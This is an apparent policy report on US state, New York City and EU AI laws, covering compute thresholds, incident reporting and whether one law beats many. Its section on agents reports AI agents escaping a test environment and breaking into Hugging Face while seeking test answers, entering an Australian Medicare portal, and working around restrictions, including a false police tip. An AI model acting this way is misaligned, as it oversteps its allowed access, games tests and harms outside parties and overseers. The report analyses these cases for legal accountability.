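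DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when software has materially influenced a decision about them. Applicants are then largely left to work out for themselves whether the decision was unfair, and one rejected applicant can rarely see a pattern. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but no one has to look for discrimination before someone complains.

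The new law also limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. This is fair when a customer misuses a product, but new harms often come from uses nobody planned. Liability for those harms will fall on the business that used the software, which usually knows less than the developer about how it works.

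The Texas act is weaker still against hard-to-foresee harms. It prohibits building or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or do a few other listed things, but a company can't intend a harm it hasn't thought of. Under the act, unequal results alone also do not prove an intent to discriminate, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

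California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about risks that lawmakers can't yet judge. Large developers design their own safety practices and publish them as frameworks, and the state checks their claims. They must update the frameworks every year, publish a report before releasing a model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*).

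A large developer also breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework, so the law enforces companies' promises much as the FTC enforces those in privacy policies. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such a rule can cover dangers the legislature never listed if the company listed them, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

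New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, before it took effect, to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's act still differs from California's in requiring developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours and in letting a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rulemaking power may matter more in the long run, since the office can respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

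### The New York City hiring law in practice

Researchers have measured compliance with only one of these laws, New York City's. It lets employers screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

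For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents, searching as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow rules, a tool meets this description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's opinion. Each employer decides whether its use meets the test and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

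Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring applications. One automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. The other tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, but they rarely open a low-scoring application. The first company needs an audit, while the second can argue that it doesn't. To prove the second company wrong, an investigator would need evidence of how its recruiters use the scores. To an outsider, a missing audit could mean a violation, a tool that falls outside the definition, or no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

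The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. This may mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also have an obvious reason to conclude that the law does not cover them.

The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city's consumer department had relied on complaints and received two in two years. Complaints were unlikely to work well, because applicants seldom know how an employer used a score. The city's helpline also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The word "potential" matters for the reasons above, but a gap that large suggests that the department's review was not thorough.

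A year of use without an audit could cost an employer about $547,000 in daily fines. If the chance of being fined is 1%, the expected penalty is less than $5,500, and an employer would save money by skipping a $20,000 audit. A national law with the same definition and complaint system would not be a stronger deterrent.

### Compute thresholds as forecasts

SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid that kind of discretion by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Doing that many in three months would take about 30,000 modern AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and the threshold excludes universities and most small companies.

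In 2023 a federal executive order used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, at a time when no known model had clearly reached it. Using the same threshold in a permanent law also relies on a forecast that dangerous abilities will keep requiring at least that much computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 passed would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Models far more capable than the ones legislators had in mind would then fall below the unchanged threshold.

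Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Outsiders had assumed much higher figures. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. He was arguing against a federal threshold of 10²⁵, which he said would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

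A law's reach could depend on which stages of training it counts. Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A law that counted only the first stage would miss a growing part of the training. Radar Digital cites three successive Claude models that were almost equally good at predicting text but, because of reinforcement learning, scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

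California avoided that mistake by defining the total to include both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anthropic's figure also seems to include the later stages, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So those models probably fall below the threshold even on California's broad count.

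New York's original text had a second test, which covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing. The text also covered some cheaper models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs. The final version follows California's definition (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The laws in Colorado, Texas and New York City have no compute threshold, so Kaplan's disclosure doesn't affect whether they apply.

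Anthropic probably remains covered and would have to keep a safety framework. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, one frontier model, and Kaplan said only that *most* of the year's models were below the threshold. But SB 53 requires a report before release only for frontier models, and it also defines critical incidents in terms of frontier models. If a covered company's smaller model does something dangerous, the company may have no duty to report it. A new company that relied entirely on efficient methods could build a highly capable model and have no obligations under either law.

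Compute thresholds can still be useful as a first filter. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, although only the legislature can change them. The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation based on its capabilities. This makes the law less dependent on the forecast behind the threshold, but it leaves companies less certain whether the law covers them.

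### Agents that acted on outside systems

An AI agent is a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said they had reached five customer datasets.

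The Hugging Face attack was followed by further disclosures, and governments had to work out which laws covered them.

| Case | Closest existing rule | Who had to be told | Possible penalty | Did a research exemption matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | SB 53; California consumer and nuisance law | Nobody under SB 53, according to the state | $2,500 per consumer-law violation for each defendant, plus profits | No |
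| Australian Medicare portal | Computer crime law | No clear duty on OpenAI to tell anyone | About A$200,000 per basic offence for a company | No |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | Federal computer crime law | No clear general duty | $200,000 per basic offence for a company | No |
| European inquiries | AI Act | The EU's AI Office, if there was a "serious incident" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possibly decisive |

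California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, but the harm must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The duty to report depends on similar conditions. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

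California's legislators had named this kind of event, but they imagined it as a catastrophe and set the reporting level accordingly. A much smaller version came first and fell below that level, although it was the sort of early evidence that SB 53 was supposed to collect.

Earlier drafts would have done better. SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's original RAISE Act also listed autonomous behaviour among its reportable incidents (Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*). Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California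 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Even if SB 53 had applied, its penalties would have been small. In the running example, a $4 million precaution cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. With fines capped at $1 million, taking it would reduce the expected penalty by at most $80,000. The cap makes more sense for paperwork requirements, since a $1 million fine can easily exceed the cost of writing a report.

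### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurer. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public, saying it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

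Staff opened the email the next day, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Most of the delay was OpenAI's. It didn't know about the breach for the first eight weeks, then waited another 29 days before telling the agency. Counted from 12 August, SB 53's 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August and New York's 72-hour limit on 15 August. But neither law would have required OpenAI to notify Australia, because both direct reports to US state officials.

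Australia had no statute dedicated to AI safety. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold, and its infrastructure law requires operators of important systems to report attacks on them. Both laws put the duty to report on the victim, which is sensible when the intruder is a criminal who won't report the intrusion. Here the intruder belonged to a company that kept records and was willing to report what had happened. The agency had not noticed the intrusion, so only the company knew about it, and the company had no clear duty to tell anyone.

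Australian law makes unauthorised access to restricted data a crime, including when conduct abroad has results in Australia. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison, or a maximum fine of about A$200,000 for a company. But prosecutors must show that someone intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI had asked its agent for research on medical spending. Australian law can attribute intent to a company based on its culture, so a prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's culture tolerated such behaviour, but no court seems to have applied this rule to software that chose its own methods. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the government would investigate whether the access broke the law. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

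### Anthropic's disclosure

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

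One incident shows how little the existing rules addressed this kind of behaviour. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

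Knowingly giving police false information is a crime in Pennsylvania, but no employee knew the information was false, and the law does not treat a model as a person. The federal computer crime statute covers intentional access without authorisation, but anybody may fill in a public form. SB 53 did not require a report, since nobody was hurt and Haiku may well be too small to count as a frontier model. One false tip does little damage, but thousands could waste a great deal of police time, and the analysis under each of these laws would be much the same until somebody was injured.

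### The European research exemption

Europe had the broadest law and the largest potential fines. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

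Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the Commission. Both companies signed a code of practice that sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Like California's law, the act defines serious incidents narrowly. Its definition covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

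Some lawyers argue that the act does not apply at all. It excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Hugging Face agents ran on experimental models in a test, which is close to what those exclusions describe.

The act's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that the exclusion does not apply to a break-in at another company, which happens outside the laboratory. But the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape may not qualify. A better argument may be that a company's duties for a model it already sells include managing risk throughout the model's life, which would let the Commission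 ask about internal tests of related versions. How far this argument applies depends on whether the agent was running on a released model, a variant of one, or a new model.

Legislators wrote the exclusion to protect researchers from rules meant for products, assuming that a model could do little harm to outsiders before its release. SB 53 has no equivalent exemption for companies, and it requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), but that would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. California's law covered the right stage of development but set its threshold for harm too high. Europe's law had larger penalties but may have excluded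 the stage at which the harm occurred.

### Whether older laws already cover the conduct

Many people doubt that these gaps call for new AI statutes, because hacking, misleading customers and behaving carelessly were already unlawful. The best evidence for this view is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, without relying on SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute whose core dates from 1872. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

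In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out. If a court agrees, the company will struggle to argue that the first incident of its kind came as a surprise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a weak defence against carelessness, since a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

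The penalty is hard to predict because it depends on what counts as one violation. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators, according to Xinhua, so counting each incident once gives roughly $400,000. If a court instead counted each misled user, and there were a million, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual deceptive communications about pelvic implants. The state is also asking for profits and a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, either of which could cost more than the fines.

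Other parts of the older law fit less well. Computer crime statutes usually require intent. Negligence claims do not, but American courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, which is mostly what Hugging Face and Services Australia suffered. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California's courts accepted it against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids. The broad statutes give California a plausible case, and a company would be unwise to ignore them, but they are much less certain than a rule specifying what a developer must do when an agent escapes.

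The older laws also depend on someone discovering the incident. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. According to the complaint, it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, which happened to have the skill to detect it. Services Australia detected nothing in June and had no reason to investigate or sue until OpenAI emailed it 83 days later.

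## Whether one comprehensive law does better than many

The agent incidents of 2026 exposed gaps in both the separate American statutes and the European Union's single AI Act, so merging laws would not by itself have closed those gaps. Defenders of state regulation argue that many rule-makers are more likely than one to catch a harm that nobody planned for, and less likely to make a mistake that affects everyone.

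### The case for many rule-makers

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that kept new companies out of the ice business unless the state agreed that customers needed them. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states could then copy the policies that worked. The Oklahoma law was an unpromising experiment because it protected existing ice companies from competition, but his argument doesn't depend on every experiment being good.

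In the 1970s, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence for a related view. Reformers wanted to merge the small police departments around American cities into larger ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods near Indianapolis that had their own small departments with similar neighbourhoods served by the city's large force. The small departments generally served residents as well or better, although larger organisations were better at specialised work such as running crime laboratories.

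Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has many independent authorities that take account of one another. A patchwork of uncoordinated rules lacks that mutual adjustment, so her findings support cooperating authorities more than they support a patchwork. Residents can also judge their local police far more easily than what an app does with their data.

When a single rule-maker makes a mistake, it affects everyone. In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies, doubts that Congress could have written good rules for social media twenty years ago, since lawmakers still can't agree on them. ITIF uses this to argue against regulating AI early, but the same reasoning also suggests that any early rules should not be national.

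Banking provides an example of a shared mistake. WatersTechnology's *Why Regulatory Consensus Is Bad* reports that Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is sceptical of the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Before the 2008 crisis, those rules let many banks hold about $1.60 of capital for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities, compared with $8 for every $100 of ordinary business loans. Banks in many countries responded to the same incentive and suffered similar losses when the ratings proved wrong.

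### Ten regulators and one new harm

Suppose ten state regulators each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a new harm. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 89%. A single national regulator with the same 20% chance would miss it 80% of the time.

This advantage depends on the regulators being independent. If ten states copy one statute, including its definitions and gaps, they tend to miss the same harms, and the chance that at least one notices a harm falls towards 20%. It stays above 20% because ten attorneys general can apply the same words to different companies. With two independent designs, the chance would be 36%, and with five it would be 67%.

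Most states based their privacy laws on Virginia's text, so there are closer to two designs than ten. States that depart from the common text face pressure to return to it. For example, *CT25 Comparative Analysis* (Lenz, 2026), a comment to Vermont's legislature, criticised one definition in a privacy bill partly because other states' laws did not use it.

Sharing responsibility may also make each regulator less alert, as Buzbee's theory predicts. But the effect would have to be very large to cancel the advantage of having more regulators. Ten independent regulators do no better than the single one only if each one's chance of noticing drops from 20% to about 2%.

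An authority that notices a harm may still fail to stop it. In the running example, a $4 million precaution prevents $8 million of expected harm. Suppose the harm is spread evenly across ten states, and an authority that notices it makes the company pay 60% of the time, but only for harm to the authority's own residents.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one authority notices | Chance that the company takes the precaution |
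|---|---|---|
| One national regulator | 20% | 20% |
| Ten states that copy one statute and miss the same harms | 20% | 20% |
| Ten independent states, each acting alone | 89% | Close to zero |
| Ten independent states, with the rest following the first to notice | 89% | 89% |

When the states act alone, two of them notice on average, and the precaution saves the company only $960,000. Nine would have to notice before it saved more than $4 million. A national regulator that notices the harm makes the precaution worth $4.8 million to the company, which is enough. Many rule-makers can therefore do much better than one or much worse, depending on whether they learn from each other. (A state like Illinois, whose penalties can far exceed the harm to its residents, may be able to change a company's decision alone.)

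Having more regulators also means more false alarms. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of banning something harmless, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Brandeis assumed that such a mistake would stay in one state. But a software company that sells the same version everywhere may apply the ban to all its customers.

### Whether states learn from each other's results

The economist and legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that states would run too few experiments. The state that goes first pays for the experiment and takes the political risk, while the others can wait and copy what works. Suppose a trial costs $3 million and has a 50% chance of producing a rule worth $2 million to each of ten states. The ten states together would gain $10 million on average, but the state running the trial would gain only $1 million, which is less than the trial costs. No state would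 pay for it alone, but a national government that counted the benefits to all ten would.

States have passed many new AI laws, but a law is a useful experiment only if someone measures its results. New York City did little to find out whether its hiring law worked, so outside researchers and state auditors had to do it.

The best-known evidence that states copy successful policies comes from children's health insurance. In 1997 Congress offered states money to insure children in low-income families and let each state design its own programme. The political scientist Craig Volden compared pairs of states over the next few years and found that states were more likely to copy programmes that had raised the share of poor children with insurance. They were also more likely to copy politically similar states.

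Politics seems to have become more important since then. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied more than 700 state policies and found that states tended to adopt the policies of nearby states in the second half of the twentieth century, but since 2000 have mainly followed states controlled by the same party. Survey experiments by Daniel Butler, Volden and colleagues found that city officials were less willing to learn about policies they disliked on ideological grounds, although evidence of success reduced this reluctance.

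Governments may not even act on the results of their own trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to how they communicated with residents, such as rewording a letter. The cities adopted the tested change after only 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. They were much more likely to adopt a change when they already sent out that kind of letter.

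Learning is probably harder still when the harm is hidden or unfamiliar. A state can count insured children every year, but it may be unable to count the harms a law prevented. Even for data breach laws, which had an outcome researchers could measure, the evidence came late. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) reports that 32 states passed breach laws in the first five years after California's took effect in 2003. Romanosky and colleagues did not publish their estimate of the laws' effect on identity theft until 2011.

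Supporters of a national privacy law say Congress can now use what the states have learned. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) describes the bill as adopting the core of an existing state consensus. But states that share a template will agree whether or not it works, and the evidence that many websites ignore opt-out requests is a reason to doubt that this consensus reflects success.

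### How ITIF reached $1 trillion

The main argument for a single law is that fifty laws cost too much to follow. In a report for ITIF, Castro and colleagues estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, counting only the costs that each state's law imposes on businesses in other states.

They scored each state by counting its privacy restrictions from a list of 15 that states passed between 2003 and 2021. They added other states' restrictions to the score, giving more weight to states with large shares of industries such as advertising and consumer finance. Then they multiplied the score by a measure of each industry's reliance on data, based on its software spending per worker. They found that profits, broadly measured, were 0.39% lower for each extra point in the resulting score.

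Castro and colleagues calculated the remaining figures mostly by multiplication. They counted ten restrictions added by California's 2018 privacy law, so their model predicts a loss of 3.9% of the state's $1.19 trillion in profits, or about $46 billion a year. For the national estimate, they assumed that every state would pass a law within 15 years and that each law would have ten, four or two restrictions. They estimated out-of-state costs at $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

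The 0.39% figure is fragile. The comparison adjusts for the size of each state's economy and for differences between years and industries, but not for other lasting differences between states. If states with many privacy rules had lower profits for some unrelated reason, the estimate would wrongly include that difference as an effect of the rules. The figure also relies mostly on narrower laws, because California's comprehensive law took effect only in 2020, and Virginia's and Colorado's had not yet taken effect when the report came out.

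Castro and colleagues checked their result against a study for California's attorney general, which put the initial cost of complying with the state's law at up to $55 billion. Their own figure, however, is an annual cost.

The model is also poorly suited to measuring the cost of *inconsistent* laws. It adds up restrictions whether or not they conflict, so a second state's identical rule counts as a further burden. In a later ITIF report, Johnson (2026) found more significant areas of agreement than of disagreement among state privacy laws. Companies can often meet similar duties with one system, although small differences in definitions still create work for lawyers and engineers. The estimate also leaves out benefits such as reduced identity theft, so it can't show whether the laws are worth having.

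A federal law would cost money too. ITIF's press release *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) presented the trillion dollars as the extra cost compared with a single federal law. Whether that is right depends on how strict the federal law is. ITIF's state-by-state figures imply total profits of about $8 trillion, so one can apply the same model to a single law.

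| Laws in force | Annual cost in ITIF's model |
|---|---|
| Fifty state laws, including costs within each state | $239 billion |
| One federal law with two restrictions | About $60 billion |
| One federal law with four restrictions | About $125 billion |
| One federal law with ten restrictions, like California's | About $310 billion |

A federal law with four restrictions would be close to the average strictness of the fifty state laws, weighted by the size of each state's economy, and would save roughly what ITIF claims. But Californians would lose more than half of the restrictions that protect them. A federal law with more than about eight restrictions would cost more than the patchwork. ITIF estimated in *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019) that a single law modelled on European or Californian rules could cost $122 billion a year.

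### Companies that answer to several federal agencies

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured the cost of divided authority more directly. They used the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, from 1994 to 2019. Software sorted the text into 100 topics, and they calculated how evenly federal agencies divided each one:

fragmentation = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

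Each s is one agency's share of the words on a topic. If one agency writes all the words, the score is zero. If two agencies split the topic 75% to 25%, the score is 0.375. Each company's score is an average across topics, weighted by how much of its annual report deals with each topic. A bank, for example, scores high because several agencies oversee most of what it does.

Companies with higher scores had higher overheads, lower productivity and slower growth. In a 2022 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues reported that when a company's score rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its return on assets the next year was lower by about 5% of a standard deviation. This effect is small for any one company, but the effect on competition looks larger. The same rise went with about six fewer close competitors, and the median company has 26.

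Inconsistent rules seem to cost companies more than duplicate ones. In the draft, the effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller when agencies usually handled a company's main topics in joint documents. Much of the burden may therefore come from agencies failing to coordinate, which they could fix without merging.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that promotions at an agency were linked to its activity, particularly when it expanded beyond its core expertise. This supports the old objection to Buzbee that officials want more territory, at least for federal agencies. In the same study, companies overseen by more agencies lobbied less, probably because they could not tell which office to influence. If so, divided authority may make it harder for an industry to capture its regulators.

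The sample covers only publicly traded companies and federal agencies, so it provides little evidence about a start-up facing fifty state laws. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry, but they had no sudden, random change in fragmentation to study, so they could show only an association. They also did not measure whether extra oversight prevented any harm, and higher compliance spending and slower growth may be what the rules intended.

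### How general-purpose models entered the European AI Act

The European Union has tried one comprehensive law instead of a patchwork. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to cover all member states. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and, for some other systems, required disclosure that people were dealing with AI. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

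The draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act banned some systems intended to manipulate people. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out that a seller could try to avoid this ban by offering a general-purpose system and letting the customer configure it. They also thought the Commission's examples of manipulation "border on the fantastical". One was an inaudible sound that made truck drivers work longer than was safe.

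National governments started discussing general-purpose systems later that year. In December 2022 they agreed on a text that would have let the Commission decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to such systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct.

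Under a deal negotiators reached in December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026, more than five years after the original proposal.

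Europe was slow, but it still had binding duties for developers of the most powerful models five months before California did. This was partly luck, because ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still under negotiation, so lawmakers could add a chapter covering these models. If the act had already passed, they would have had to reopen it.

### How a single law changes after it passes

Only new legislation can change the AI Act's list of banned practices. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own, through a delegated act, unless Parliament or the national governments object. But any added use must fall within one of eight areas already in the act, such as employment or education, and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

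The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) interprets this as requiring a "demonstrable and comparable risk", not just a new technology or public concern. That guards against panic but makes it hard to add a harm that has no record. This power may not be available yet, since *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the act, gives December 2027 as its starting date. The European Commission's *Article 112* doesn't require the Commission to review the eight areas themselves until August 2028.

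The Commission must check both lists every year. When it consulted member states in May and June 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had little experience of applying it. One country suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread dangerous malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough and put the idea aside for further monitoring.

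The Grok scandal led to the first new ban, on AI systems that create intimate images of real people without their consent. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Lawmakers set it to start in December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. This was fast for the EU, and possible because lawmakers could add the ban to a package of amendments to the act that the Commission had already proposed in November 2025. American privacy provisions have often passed the same way, as additions to larger bills.

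The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains those amendments, extends the ban beyond systems built for the purpose to any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, unless the developer has taken reasonable precautions. Like Connecticut's chatbot law, the ban applies a flexible standard to a specific kind of harm, so covering a different abuse of the same tools would require another amendment.

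The same package postponed the act's central rules, the duties for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and lending. These were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The main reasons they gave were that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would follow and that many member states had not set up enforcement authorities.

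A comprehensive law may not stay comprehensive. The amendments moved AI in machinery mostly back under the machinery law because the two sets of rules overlapped. They also let the Commission limit the act's requirements where another product law gives equivalent protection.

### One data protection law and many national authorities

The GDPR has been in force much longer than the AI Act, so it is a better test of enforcement. It gives people in every EU country broadly the same rights, but national authorities enforce it. For a company that operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU office takes the lead. Other national authorities can object to its draft decision, and the board of European privacy regulators settles any dispute they can't resolve.

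Two cases show how much this arrangement can matter. In May 2018, as the GDPR took effect, noyb complained that Google and Facebook were forcing users to consent to the use of their data. Google's Irish office did not yet have power over the relevant decisions, so no regulator had the lead. The French regulator took the Google case and fined the company €50 million in January 2019, about eight months later.

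Ireland's regulator led the case against Facebook. In October 2021 it circulated a draft decision that accepted Facebook's legal basis for using the data and proposed a fine of up to €36 million for failing to explain that basis clearly. Other authorities objected, and the European board overruled the Irish regulator on the legal basis. The Irish regulator fined Facebook €210 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint.

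The complaints differed in detail, and one pair of cases isn't enough to tell how much time the procedure generally adds. But in the Facebook case, sharing authority had both a drawback and a benefit. Waiting for one lead regulator delayed the decision, while the other regulators' objections raised the fine to nearly six times Ireland's highest proposal.

National procedures also caused trouble, because the GDPR left countries to decide much of how an authority handles a complaint, including which documents the complainant can see. In 2025 the EU adopted another regulation to align these procedures for cross-border cases. From April 2027, it will generally give the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with extra time for complex cases.

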